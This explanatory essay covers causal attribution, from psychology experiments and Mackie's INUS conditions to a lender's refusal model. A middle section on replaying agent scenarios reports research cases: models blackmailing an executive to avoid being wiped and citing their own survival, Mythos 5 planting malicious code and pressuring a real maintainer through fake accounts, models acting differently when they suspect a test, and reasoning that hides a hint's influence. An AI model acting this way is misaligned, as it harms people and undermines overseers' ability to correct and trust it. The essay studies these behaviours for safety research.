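The second experiment tested normality. Seventy-eight students read one story about corn and one about dandelions. In the corn story, five fields had the same sunlight and water, but only some had rich soil, and corn matured only in those. In the dandelion story, soil and water were the same across a yard, and dandelions grew only in the sunny parts. Cheng and Novick also varied how common the favourable condition was. For example, four of the five fields had rich soil in one version and only one did in the other.

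| Story | Share calling nutrients a cause | Share calling sunlight a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Corn, rich soil common | 91% | 12% |
| Corn, rich soil rare | 89% | 11% |
| Dandelions, sunlight common | 11% | 95% |
| Dandelions, sunlight rare | 3% | 91% |

The students called a factor a cause when it varied within the story and a condition when it did not. It made no discernible difference whether the factor was common or rare, or whether the result was welcome, like the corn, or unwelcome, like the dandelions. These results exclude the 11 to 17 per cent of students whose answers showed they had a different comparison in mind, but including them did not change the pattern.

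The experiment shows how people judge causes once a story has fixed the comparison. Someone who receives a refusal letter has to choose a comparison without that help, and the experiment did not test how people do this. Each story also had only one relevant factor that varied, so the students never had to choose between two such factors.

### Do "cause" and "allow" mean different things?

In *Naive causality*, Goldvarg and Johnson-Laird (2001) reject the assumption that causes and enabling conditions are logically alike. In their theory, people understand a causal claim by imagining which combinations of events are possible. "A causes B" rules out A happening without B, so a cause is sufficient for its effect in the circumstances. "A allows B", in its usual sense, rules out B happening without A, so an enabling condition is necessary for the effect.

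Their reply to Mill uses the example of an explosion in a tank. If only a spark in combustible vapour can cause an explosion, the spark and the vapour play the same part, as Mill thought. But suppose a naked flame would also ignite the vapour. An explosion is then possible without a spark but not without vapour, so the vapour allows the explosion, and the spark causes it when vapour is present. If something else could replace the vapour but nothing could replace the spark, their roles would be reversed.

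We can check the lender's rule in the same way by asking which combinations of a factor and a refusal can occur.

| Factor | Present, refused | Present, not refused | Absent, refused | Absent, not refused | Relation to refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, among all applications | yes | yes | no | yes | allows |
| F, among complete applications | yes | no | yes | yes | causes |
| I and D together, among complete applications | yes | no | yes | yes | causes |
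| I alone, among complete applications | yes | yes | yes | yes | allows, in the weakest sense only |

The completed form counts as an enabling condition, and the two grounds for refusal count as causes. A program could derive this from the rule without information about what is normal and without first holding the form constant, which is a clear advantage over using the focal set.

But the result depends on there being more than one ground for refusal. If the lender ignored defaults, the rule for everyone would be R = A ∧ I ∧ D, and the form, the income and the debt would all be enabling conditions. If the lender never refused anyone without high debt, the rule would be R = A ∧ D ∧ (I ∨ F). High debt would then be an enabling condition, just like the completed form, though few loan officers would treat it as background. The theory distinguishes factors that every route to the outcome requires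 from factors that have substitutes, which often but not always matches the distinction people draw.

Goldvarg and Johnson-Laird tested the theory with two groups of 20 Princeton students. The first group listed what was possible and impossible given sentences such as "Running the new application will cause the computer to crash". Nineteen of the 20 usually gave "will cause" one of the predicted meanings. The results for "will allow" matched the predictions less closely because some students read it more strictly than expected.

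The second group identified the cause and the enabling condition in short descriptions that did not use either word. In one, a new fertilizer makes poor flowers grow well if there is good sunlight, but without good sunlight they do not grow well even with the fertilizer. Another swapped the roles of sunlight and fertilizer. The students gave the expected answers 85 per cent of the time, although neither factor was constant. This counts against Cheng and Novick's claim that an enabling condition must be constant across the cases being compared.

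The wording may have helped people tell the two factors apart, though. The psychologists Kuhnmünch and Beller argued in 2005 that linguistic cues guide people in such tasks. Goldvarg and Johnson-Laird varied the order in which they mentioned the factors, but the last sentence of the description always identified the enabling condition as the one whose absence prevented growth.

The debate has continued in work on law. *Causes, Enablers and the Law* (Frosch, Cowley-Cunningham and Johnson-Laird, 2019) reports three experiments in which people again distinguished causes from enablers. *Causation, the Law, and Mental Models* (Johnson-Laird and Bucciarelli, 2023) sets out one test for causes and another for enablers.

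Steven Sloman and colleagues proposed a rival theory in 2009 based on structural causal models. "A causes B" corresponds to an equation in which A alone fixes the value of B, while "A enables B" corresponds to one in which B also needs some further factor. Under the lender's full rule, a default has no effect without a complete application, so both the default and the complete application only enable a refusal. The default becomes a cause only if the modeller leaves the complete application out of the equation. But that means deciding in advance that it is background, which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

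### Adding normality to a causal model

Joseph Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock took up Hart and Honoré's idea in *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2015). They use a structural causal model to identify the actual causes and add a ranking of situations from more to less normal. To show that an outcome depends on a factor, one describes an altered situation in which the outcome does not occur. The more normal that situation is, the better a cause the factor is.

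Each of Ana's three causes has its own altered situation:

- for A, an incomplete application with low income and high debt
- for I, a complete application with high debt only
- for D, a complete application with low income only

If applications are normally complete and bad marks are unusual, the first situation is less normal than what actually happened, and the other two are more normal. The completed form therefore ranks last, as it should.

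The ranking also helps with Ben, whose completed form had the highest responsibility score. Removing his default and his low income leaves a complete application with one bad mark, which is more normal than an incomplete application with three. The default and low income together therefore rank above the completed form, even though removing them takes more changes.

Which factor counts as the better cause depends on where the ranking comes from. Suppose the same model serves a second lender whose customers are mostly students. Low income is normal there, so an application like Ana's but with a higher income would be unusual. Her high debt therefore becomes the better cause, even though the model and her application are the same at both lenders. The ranking can also mix different standards. High debt may be common among applicants but still violate the lender's guidelines, and Halpern and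 Hitchcock's framework leaves the modeller to decide which standard matters more.

### Rare causes and common causes

The ranking only partly captures a pattern found in experiments published between 2015 and 2023. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) reports that people prefer to cite the abnormal cause when an outcome needs two factors together, but the normal one when either factor would have been enough.

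The ranking gives the right answer in the first kind of case but a tie in the second. Whether we want to show that Ben's refusal depends on his default or on his combination of low income and high debt, we have to remove the default and break up the combination. The altered situation is the same for both grounds, so its normality cannot favour either.

Harding and colleagues derive both halves of the pattern from the purpose of explanation. They treat every actual cause as equally real and ask which one is most useful to mention. A speaker often does not know why the listener wants an explanation, so she imagines that the listener will later have to influence similar outcomes. In this imagined task, the listener chooses one factor to change and scores a point whenever changing it would change the outcome. The speaker cites the cause that would lead the listener to the highest score.

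Their example is a fire in a house with a thatched roof during a drought. Suppose 10 per cent of houses have thatched roofs, droughts occur 60 per cent of the time, and the two are independent. If a fire needs both, changing the roof makes a difference only during a drought, so the roof scores 0.6. If either is enough, changing the roof makes a difference only when there is no drought, so it scores 0.4.

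| A fire needs | Score for the roof | Score for the drought | Better cause to cite |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 0.6 | 0.1 | the roof, which is rare |
| either | 0.4 | 0.9 | the drought, which is common |

With yes/no factors, this score is a causal version of Cheng and Novick's contrast. It also shows why the later experiments need not conflict with theirs. When an outcome needs several factors together, each factor's score is the probability that the others are present. In the corn story the others were always present, so rich soil scores 1 whether it is common or rare. Normality matters when two or more factors vary, a case Cheng and Novick did not test.

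Suppose that, among complete applications without a default, 20 per cent show low income and 70 per cent show high debt, independently of each other. A refusal like Ana's needs both, so income scores 0.7 and debt 0.2, and by this measure the lender should mention her income. Now suppose that 95 per cent of applications are complete and 40 per cent of applicants give grounds for refusal. The completed form then scores 0.4 and the grounds score 0.95. But if the form is so long that only 10 per cent of applicants finish it, the form still scores 0.4 while the grounds score only 0.1, so the lender should tell Ana that it refused her because she finished the form. This explanation is far less convincing than the parallel one about oxygen in the factory, so people must consider more than rarity when they choose a cause.

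Harding and colleagues cite evidence that people who know which of two factors is rare can infer, from the one a speaker mentions, whether the outcome needed both or only one. An applicant whose refusal letter mentions a rare feature may therefore conclude that something more common was also necessary. That conclusion could be wrong if a program chose the feature differently from the way a person would.

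The best answer changes again when the speaker knows what the listener will do with the information. A neighbour deciding whether to replace his own thatched roof needs to hear about the roof, however common such roofs are. Harding and colleagues also discuss a road death that a doctor attributes to haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to faulty brakes and a planner to tall shrubbery. All four could be right, but they are talking to people with different decisions to make.

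Which condition counts as the trigger therefore depends partly on the audience. Cheng and Novick's first experiment seems to be evidence against this, since their students classified causes almost the same way for the alien and the mother. Harding and colleagues can explain this result if, roughly as they suggest, people who judge causes imagine an all-purpose listener instead of the person in front of them.

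### Refused rather than what?

The completed form is a poor explanation of Ana's refusal even if few people complete it, probably because she is asking why the lender refused her rather than approving her. Approval also requires a complete application. *Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) builds on the philosopher Peter Lipton's rule for such questions. To explain why one thing happened rather than another, one must cite a cause of the first that has no counterpart in the history of the second not happening. David Lewis proposed a simpler version, in which one cites something in the actual history that would have been absent if the alternative had occurred. Ana's form would still have been complete if the lender had approved her, so it does not explain why the lender refused her instead.

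Miller gives the example of a program that classifies a picture as a crow. An explanation of this decision could cite the beak, feathers, wings and colour. But if the question is why the program chose "crow" rather than "magpie", the explanation should cite only what differs, such as the absence of white feathers, and leave out the beak, which a magpie also has.

A different alternative can also make completing the form the trigger. Suppose Ana asks why the lender refused her application rather than leaving it pending, as it did with a friend's. The friend also has a low income and high debt but never finished the form, so the right answer is now that Ana completed hers. Neither the model nor her application has changed, so no test of the model could have settled which factor was the trigger before she said what she was comparing the refusal with.

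Miller also describes a test by the philosopher Germund Hesslow that is precise enough to apply to the lender's rule. It explains why an object differs from a set of reference cases, and a factor must pass two conditions:

1. If the reference cases had had the factor, the outcome would have occurred in them too.
2. If the object had lacked the factor, the outcome would not have occurred in it.

Hesslow's example is a barn that burns down after someone drops a cigarette. Oxygen fails the first condition because barns that don't burn have oxygen too. Similarly, Ana's completed form fails if the reference cases are approved applicants, because they also completed the form. Her high debt passes if the reference cases are approved applicants with low incomes, and her low income passes if they are approved applicants with high debts. If the reference cases include both kinds of applicant, neither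 factor passes alone, but the two pass together.

The second condition is the but-for test. In Ben's case, only the completed form passes it, but the form fails the first condition. No single feature therefore explains why the lender refused him rather than approving him, so we again have to consider combinations of features.

People can also ask about two real cases, such as "Why did you refuse me but approve my colleague?" Miller calls these bi-factual questions and knew of no work in explainable AI that addressed them. As evidence of some demand for answers, he cites a study of clinicians who used an AI system for diagnosis in intensive care, some of whom wanted to see earlier patients with similar symptoms but not necessarily the same diagnosis. In Ana's case, the whole answer is her debt if her colleague has the same income but little debt, or her income if the colleague has the same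 debt but a good income.

Contrasts handle the completed form better than the other proposals, and they don't require ranking what is normal. But someone has to supply the alternative. Miller's survey of the social sciences found that people often leave it unspoken and expect the other person to infer it. A loan officer can usually guess what Ana has in mind or ask her. An automated letter has to use one alternative for everyone, and "approved" is a reasonable choice for a loan. A chatbot's answer could have differed in many ways, so there may be no obvious alternative.

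### Why the model responds this way at all

The philosopher Fred Dretske used "triggering cause" in a different sense, which he contrasted with "structuring cause" in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, illustrate the distinction with a garage door that opens on a hot day. Rising temperature bent a metal strip in a thermostat, which closed a circuit and started the door's motor. This triggering explanation doesn't explain why someone connected a thermostat to a garage door, and that reason is the structuring cause. Perhaps the owner wanted to cool the house, let the dog out or play a joke.

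Training is the structuring cause of a model's behaviour. Ana's application triggered the refusal through the network's internal values, but it does not explain why those values lead to a refusal. The explanation lies in the training, for example in the lender's use of loans from a recession.

Dretske's main example is closer to machine learning than the garage door is. A rat gets food if it presses a lever while a light is on. At first, the rat's internal response to the light has no effect on its paw. After enough rewards, the response causes the paw to press the lever, because pressing it had produced food only when the light was on. The rewards, rather than an engineer, made this connection. Training similarly strengthens the link between an internal value and an output when that link improves the model's results on the training examples.

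Dretske's distinction does not separate triggers from enabling conditions in the sense used so far. Ana's completed form and her high debt are both triggering causes in his sense, because both were part of the input that produced this refusal. Structuring causes also include enabling conditions. Training needed electricity as well as loan records, but we would not cite the electricity to explain how the model treats low incomes.

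The distinction is still useful because people who disagree about the cause of a refusal may be asking different questions. Ana mainly wants to know what in her application led to it, and citing the recession would not tell her what to change. A regulator who suspects that the lender treats poor applicants unfairly wants to know why the model responds to low income as it does, which Ana's debt does not explain.

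### What is normal for a feature or an activation?

All of these proposals except Goldvarg and Johnson-Laird's need something that the model does not contain: a set of cases to compare, a standard of normality, a listener's purpose or an alternative outcome. When people talk about fires and plane crashes, they supply this from shared knowledge, such as that air contains oxygen and that a component ought to work. They often have no such agreement about a learned system.

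People can at least discuss what input features mean, but "normal" is still ambiguous. A lender could take a normal income to be what is usual in the training data, among its current applicants or in the country as a whole, or what its own guidelines require. If the model was trained on loans from prosperous areas, an income could be unusually low compared with the training data but common among current applicants. A program that ranks causes by normality has to use one of these standards, and the applicant cannot judge its answer without knowing which.

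It is even harder to say what is normal for an activation, because nobody specified in advance what a given unit in a network should do. The usual experimental methods choose a standard implicitly. Overwriting a unit with zero assumes that zero is its normal value, while overwriting it with its average assumes that the average is. Suppose that a unit's average value is 5, that it falls to 0 on one prompt, and that the model gives a harmful answer only because of the fall. Setting the unit to zero changes nothing, so a researcher would conclude that it did not matter, even though setting it to 5 prevents the harmful answer.

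Activation patching doesn't need a general standard for separating causes from conditions because it uses a particular comparison run. Whatever the two runs share counts as background, just as contrasting Ana's outcome with approval removes the completed form from the explanation. This works well if the researcher has a good reason for choosing that comparison run. Components that count as background in one comparison may count as causes in another.

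One possible standard comes from Dretske's account. If training linked a unit to an output because the unit reliably signalled something, then signalling it could count as the unit's function, and a unit that signalled it falsely would be malfunctioning. To establish this, a researcher would have to know why training formed the link, which is usually harder to find out than what the unit did on one occasion. Until researchers can routinely find this out, a researcher who calls an activation the trigger of an output needs to state which other value she compared it with and why she chose it.

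## Can replaying a scenario show what triggered a language model's behaviour?

Language models increasingly work as agents that read email, run programs and act on what they find. When an agent does something harmful, investigators can rarely name the components responsible, but they can usually run the scenario again with one thing changed:

1. Run the original scenario many times and count how often the behaviour occurs.
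2. Change one element, such as a sentence in an email that the model reads.
3. Run the changed version many times and compare the rates.

Changing an element of the scenario intervenes on the model's input, and the original scenario is the comparison needed to identify a trigger. But unlike the lender's model, a language model usually gives different answers to the same input, because a program picks each word at random, favouring those with higher logits. The same emails can lead to blackmail in one run and a polite appeal in the next, so replaying the scenario can only show that an element makes the behaviour more or less likely.

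### How many runs are enough?

If the behaviour occurs in a share p₁ of n runs of one version and a share p₂ of n runs of the other, the standard error of the difference is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n).

The true difference usually lies within about two standard errors of the observed one. For rates near 50 per cent, this gives the following margins.

| Runs of each version | Margin of error |
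|---|---|
| 25 | ±28 points |
| 100 | ±14 points |
| 400 | ±7 points |

With 25 runs, only a very large effect can be distinguished from chance, and halving the margin of error takes four times as many runs. The formula for that margin fails when the observed rate is 0 or 100 per cent. For example, a behaviour that occurs in all 25 runs could still have a true rate as low as 86 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

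The behaviour must also occur often enough for a replay to show a change. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?* (Hryszko, 2026) reports 3,000 trials with four models, testing whether the way a prompt describes a model's relationships affects how often the model coerces people. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro did so often enough for a useful comparison. Changing the description, while keeping the model's goals and instructions the same, reduced its rate of coercion from 41.5 to 19.0 per cent.

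At those rates, we would expect 415 coercive outputs in 1,000 runs with the original prompt and 190 with the new one. If we could repeat the 415 runs with the same random draws and the new prompt, at most 190 would still be coercive. So at least 225 of the 415, or 54 per cent, depended on the original wording, but we can't tell from the rates which individual outputs did.

Percentage points can mislead when a behaviour is rare. A rise from 1 to 5 per cent is a fivefold increase, but in percentage points it equals a rise from 50 to 54. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares odds, the probability that the behaviour occurs divided by the probability that it does not. Doubling the odds raises a rate of 5 per cent to nearly 10, or a rate of 33 per cent to about 50.

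### Threats and conflicting goals

Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* put models in fictional companies and tested whether they acted against their employers. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of that study's blackmail scenario. An email assistant called Alex learns that the company's chief technology officer, Kyle, will wipe it at 5 p.m. and install a replacement with different priorities. Other emails reveal that Kyle is having an affair.

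The scenario contains two possible triggers, the threat of replacement and the conflict between Alex's goals and the company's. Keeping or removing each one gives four versions. The rates in this table are invented to show two patterns researchers might find.

| Scenario contains | If either factor is enough | If both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 10% |
| Threat only | 90% | 10% |
| Goal conflict only | 90% | 10% |
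| Both | 90% | 90% |

Researchers need all four versions to tell these patterns apart. If they remove only one factor at a time from the full scenario, they see no effect in the first pattern, as with Ben's two grounds for refusal. If they average over the other factor, they find that the threat raises the rate by 40 points in both columns.

Hryszko reports that models in Anthropic's study resorted to blackmail even when their replacement shared their goals, so the threat of replacement was sometimes enough without a goal conflict. Hryszko also reports that in a later experiment by Gomez with ten models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 coerced people without a goal conflict or an imminent threat, so neither factor was necessary for those two models. The compromising information may have been enough to prompt the behaviour, but testing that would require a version of the scenario without it.

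Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues varied the two factors on a much larger scale. They collected 628,653 samples from 23 models in 11 scenarios, setting 12 elements independently at random. Most of the behaviour they studied was milder than blackmail, such as hiding a message that recommended discontinuing the AI. Goal conflicts and instructions to pursue a goal were among the elements with the largest effects. When either clearly affected a model in a given scenario, it increased the behaviour in 92 per cent of cases, while threats had less consistent effects.

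Their analysis does not settle whether a threat and a conflict work separately or only together. It fits the equation

log(odds) = b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂),

where F₁ to F₁₂ are the elements, each c is the effect of one element, and b sets the starting level. The equation has no term for combinations. Applied to the invented rates above, it would give the threat the same effect in both columns. The researchers have published their transcripts, so someone could add the missing term.

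They also warn that the way researchers build these scenarios can bias the results. A first draft often produces no bad behaviour, so researchers adjust the wording until some appears. If they do this with the threat present and then remove the threat, the rate of bad behaviour will probably fall even if threats don't make the model more likely to misbehave, because the researchers picked wording that happened to work with the threat in place. Anthropic's team made adjustments of this kind. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues reduced the problem by testing each adjustment on random combinations of elements and randomly chosen models.

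Even a reliable trigger may not reveal a motive. In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips. The newest Claude models in the study almost always sent the email when there was no goal conflict. When they held back, they often asked the user for clarification, which is a reasonable response to a disagreement.

### Replaying an attack on a real person

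In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. The model tried to plant malicious code in a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", so an obvious hypothesis was that it attacked the maintainer because it mistook the maintainer for part of the simulation.

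Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, used replays to investigate what triggered the model's submission of malicious code. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the submission and added up to 16 clarifications. Some indicated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise, and one stated that the attack would affect real people. The model then continued with simulated tools, so it could not harm anyone. The researchers ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to all 16.

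Supplying the missing information did not reduce the attacks, as it should have if the lack of that information had been a but-for cause. With all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in 25 out of 25 runs, counting runs in which it only prepared the next step. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 out of 25. Despite the small sample, the true rate with the prohibition is very likely between 3 and 31 per cent, far below the rate without it. The lack of an explicit prohibition was therefore a but-for cause of most of the continued attacks, though few people would call it the trigger.

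The clarifications added to what Mythos 5 read may not have changed the conclusions that guided its actions. In separate runs, the researchers asked it directly about the attack. After about four clarifications, it correctly answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope, yet it attacked in replays that contained the same information.

In the runs with all 16 clarifications, the researchers also questioned Mythos 5 after every turn. As the attack progressed, it answered more often that the maintainer was simulated. New evidence does not seem to explain the trend. Another model reviewed the tool outputs and judged that they counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of the 25 runs, and in favour of a link in only 1. The belief that the maintainer was simulated may therefore have been partly an effect of pursuing the attack. Järviniemi, Souly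 and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", although they rely on the model's own answers to detect it.

The replays provide more evidence about what kept the attack going than about what started it. By the time of the summary, Mythos 5 had already set up a fake account, prepared malicious files and planned the code change. These steps were the same in every run, so the replays could not measure their effect.

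### Does a stated motive cause the action?

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. In the blackmail scenario, one wrote, "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." To find out whether such a sentence affects the outcome, researchers resample the reasoning:

1. Keep the text up to the sentence and delete the rest.
2. Let the model write a new continuation, and repeat this many times.
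3. Select the continuations that start with a sentence of different meaning.
4. Compare their outcomes with those of continuations that follow the original sentence.

*Thought Anchors* (2025) used this method to compare different kinds of sentences in two reasoning models. Sentences that made plans or dealt with uncertainty affected the answer more than sentences that carried out calculations or recalled facts.

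Macar and colleagues resampled 20 blackmail runs from each of four models, with 100 continuations per sentence. A model may leave an idea out of a resampled sentence and then state it a few sentences later, much as a backup attention head takes over when researchers remove the original. They therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the text, then compared the outcomes again.

Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts to remove them, and removing them made almost no difference to the outcomes. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of outcomes have identical proportions, was about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that formed a plan had larger effects, which is less surprising because a sentence planning a threatening email is already close to the act.

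The result suggests that stating the motive did not cause the blackmail, but the threat to Alex could still have caused it. The email announcing the wipe could have led to both the sentence about survival and the blackmail, and deleting the sentence leaves the email in place. Macar and colleagues also acknowledge that a model's internal processing may differ from what it writes.

A model's reasoning can also fail to mention what caused its answer. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as that a professor favoured answer B. They chose 40 cases in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the start of its reasoning into a prompt that lacked the hint and let the model finish. The more of the reasoning they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase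 was usually gradual. The hint had slightly influenced many steps, so no single sentence was the trigger.

Resampling also works better than writing new sentences by hand. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten doubts or ethical objections into the reasoning, the rate of blackmail barely changed. Similar sentences that the model itself produced at that point reduced blackmail by up to 100 per cent.

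UK AISI's replays warrant caution because its researchers wrote the clarifications themselves, and in one run the model's reasoning included a remark about contradictions in the summary. The clarifications changed Mythos 5's answers to direct questions, so it did not simply ignore them. But they might have affected its actions more if it had discovered the same facts itself.

### Conditions that never change

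A replay measures the effects of only the elements that researchers vary. In the blackmail scenario, Alex can read other people's email and send messages, only Kyle can stop the wipe, and the other managers are unreachable. Blackmail might be impossible or pointless without some of these enabling conditions, but researchers cannot learn this by comparing versions that all include them.

Gomez found one such condition by giving models an independently run channel for raising concerns. According to Hryszko, this cut the average blackmail rate across ten models from 38.73 to 1.21 per cent. The lack of such a channel was therefore necessary for most of the blackmail. An experiment that varied only the threat and the goals would not have shown this.

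In Hryszko's trials, changing the description of the model's relationships reduced coercion by 22 points when the model had a scratchpad for its reasoning, and by 7.4 points when it did not. If every trial had included a scratchpad, the change in wording would have seemed to have a large effect with or without one.

The July incident depended on conditions that UK AISI had created deliberately. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents had access to the open internet, and the testers had disabled some safety filters. Agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those 10 were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

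All 43 runs had internet access, so it cannot explain why those 9 went wrong and the other 34 did not. But the model could not have reached real people without it. Part of the difference between the runs may come from the random choice of words rather than from anything in the scenario.

A broader simulation by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues suggests that practical ability is another enabling condition. Across 100 invented cybersecurity scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs. When it did not, it mainly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, such as failing to create an account. Researchers could test this by making accounts easier or harder to create, though they could not test every combination of tools and permissions.

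### When the model suspects a test

Changing one element of a scenario can also make it look more or less like a test. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues found that adding a goal conflict made Claude 4.5 models more likely to remark that they were being tested, at most doubling the odds. A goal conflict can therefore affect behaviour both directly and through the suspicion it raises. If suspicion makes a model behave better, the difference in rates will understate the direct effect.

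There is some evidence that a model's behaviour depends on whether it treats the scenario as real. Hryszko reports that models in Anthropic's 2025 study used blackmail more often when their reasoning treated the scenario as real. In UK AISI's simulations, newer Anthropic models attacked less than Mythos 5 but more often suspected that their alignment was being tested. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the models had become safer or better at recognising tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of its simulated runs that its tool results were fabricated. Because of similar suspicions, the researchers left it out of their main analysis of the replays.

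The results for Mythos 5 are easier to interpret, because its reasoning mentioned in only 9 per cent of the replays that the tool results might be simulated. But written reasoning may not reveal every suspicion. In the broader simulation, Mythos 5 considered in only 2 per cent of runs that it might be in an alignment test, but when researchers asked afterwards what the simulation was for, it identified an alignment test 45 per cent of the time. The question may have prompted some of those answers.

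Discarding the runs in which a model voices suspicion would not solve the problem. If a goal conflict raises suspicion, this would remove more of the runs with a conflict, and the remaining runs may differ in other ways that affect behaviour. A better approach would be to make both versions equally convincing before comparing them, and to check that suspicion occurs at a similar rate in each.

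## How does a regularity account identify causes?

Under a regularity account, a condition is a cause if it belongs to a combination of conditions that guarantees the outcome and includes no unnecessary conditions. This differs from the methods described so far, which compare what happened with something that did not happen, such as an application without the default or a run with a different email.

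David Hume gave the classic version in 1739. For Hume, a cause comes just before its effect and next to it in space, and events like the cause are always followed by events like the effect. But a cock regularly crows before sunrise without causing it. Mill tried to exclude such cases in 1843 by requiring a law of nature. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) reconstructs his view, the cause is all the conditions that together guarantee the effect, including the absence of anything that would prevent it. This definition allows the cause to include conditions that aren't needed for the effect. If Ben's form had also recorded his favourite colour, the colour could have been part of the cause of his refusal.

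### Mackie's INUS conditions

J. L. Mackie, who set out his theory in 1965 and revised it in 1974, removed the superfluous conditions. He started from minimally sufficient conditions, which are combinations of factors that guarantee the outcome but would not if any one factor were missing.

We can find these combinations for the lender's rule by taking a refused application and dropping features. Ben's application is complete (A) and shows low income (I), high debt (D) and a recent default (F). The model refuses every application with all four features.

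1. Drop I. The model still refuses every application with A, D and F.
2. Drop D. The model still refuses every application with A and F.
3. Try to drop A or F. Neither guarantees a refusal alone, so both must stay.

A ∧ F is therefore minimally sufficient. If we drop F first, we end up with A ∧ I ∧ D, and we cannot drop anything more. Ana's application also leads to A ∧ I ∧ D, and the other three kinds of refused application lead to A ∧ F. With ↔ for "if and only if", the full regularity is

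R ↔ (A ∧ I ∧ D) ∨ (A ∧ F).

This is the lender's original rule, rewritten as a list of alternatives. A default alone is insufficient for a refusal, because the application may be incomplete. It is a non-redundant part of A ∧ F, because a complete application alone does not guarantee a refusal. A ∧ F is sufficient but unnecessary, because the model refused Ana without a default. The default is therefore an INUS condition: an *insufficient* but *non-redundant* part of an *unnecessary* but *sufficient* condition. Low income and high debt also qualify, as parts of A ∧ I ∧ D. So does the complete application, unless we treat it as part of the causal field, the circumstances we hold fixed when we ask the question.

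On Mackie's theory, a factor caused a particular outcome if it is at least an INUS condition and every other member of its combination was present. ("At least" covers factors that are sufficient or necessary on their own.) The causes of Ana's refusal are A, I and D. In Ben's case both combinations were present, so A, F, I and D all count as causes. The theory can handle his overdetermined refusal because each part of a combination is still needed within that combination, even when the other combination is present.

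Mackie did not always draw this conclusion. The University of Idaho's *INUS Analysis of Causation*, a handout on the 1965 paper, includes a further condition that people often have in mind when they say that one thing caused another, namely that every sufficient combination lacking the factor was absent. Ben's default fails this condition because A ∧ I ∧ D was present, and his income and debt fail because A ∧ F was present. Only the completed form passes, because every sufficient combination includes it. The but-for test gives the same answer. In 1974 Mackie described the ordinary idea of a cause as something "necessary in the circumstances", and the University of Notre Dame's *Notes on Chapter 1 of Mackie's The Cement of the Universe* list overdetermination among the problems this created for him. The formula gives a better answer for Ben without these additions.

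### A test for the courts

Overdetermination also arises in tort law, which governs who must pay for a wrongful harm. Suppose two factories each release enough poison to kill all the fish in a river. Under the but-for test, each factory's owner can argue that the fish would have died anyway.

In 1985 the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a test that blocks this reply. Under this test, a condition was a cause if it was a *necessary element of a sufficient set* (NESS) of conditions that actually existed. One factory's poison and the state of the river were together enough to kill the fish. The state of the river alone was not enough, so that factory's release was a cause, and so was the other factory's by the same reasoning. The condition must be necessary for the set to be sufficient, even if the harm would have happened without it. Ben's default passes as a member of the set {A, F}, and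 his income and debt pass as members of {A, I, D}.

Wright requires the set to be *causally* sufficient, meaning that it must fit the conditions of a causal law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that his test therefore relies on our already knowing which laws are causal. This need not be a problem for a court that can ask a toxicologist. But philosophers call a definition of causation reductive only if it uses no causal notions, so Wright's test is not reductive. Hume's successors wanted a reductive theory, and the main obstacle was an example about factory hooters.

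### The Manchester hooters

Mueller complains that regularity theories confuse correlation with causation. For example, factory hooters sound in Manchester at five o'clock, and a moment later workers in London go home. Both events happen because it is five o'clock, so the hooters do not cause the Londoners to leave.

Let T mean that it is five o'clock, M that the Manchester hooters sound and L that the London workers leave. W and S stand for the other conditions needed in Manchester and London, such as working equipment. X is anything else that would set off the Manchester hooters, and E is anything else that would send the Londoners home. Then:

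- M ↔ (T ∧ W) ∨ X
- L ↔ (T ∧ S) ∨ E

Suppose the Manchester hooters sound, nothing unusual has set them off, and the London conditions are in place (M ∧ ¬X ∧ S). Then T ∧ W must have set off the hooters, so it must be five o'clock (T). T and S together guarantee that the Londoners leave (L). So M ∧ ¬X ∧ S is sufficient for L, and it stops being sufficient if we drop any member. The Manchester hooters are therefore an INUS condition of the Londoners' departure, and Mackie's theory wrongly counts them as a cause.

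Mackie knew this and concluded that his theory was at best incomplete. He proposed adding a requirement of causal priority, which means roughly that someone could have prevented the effect by preventing the cause. The Manchester hooters fail this requirement because silencing them would not have kept anyone at work in London. But the requirement brings back the counterfactuals that a regularity theory was supposed to avoid, and Mackie was not satisfied with his own analysis of priority.

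Gerd Graßhoff and Michael May found a better solution in 2001. Mackie had removed redundant members from each combination but had not checked whether a whole combination was redundant. With the hooters included, the list for London reads

L ↔ (M ∧ ¬X ∧ S) ∨ (T ∧ S) ∨ E.

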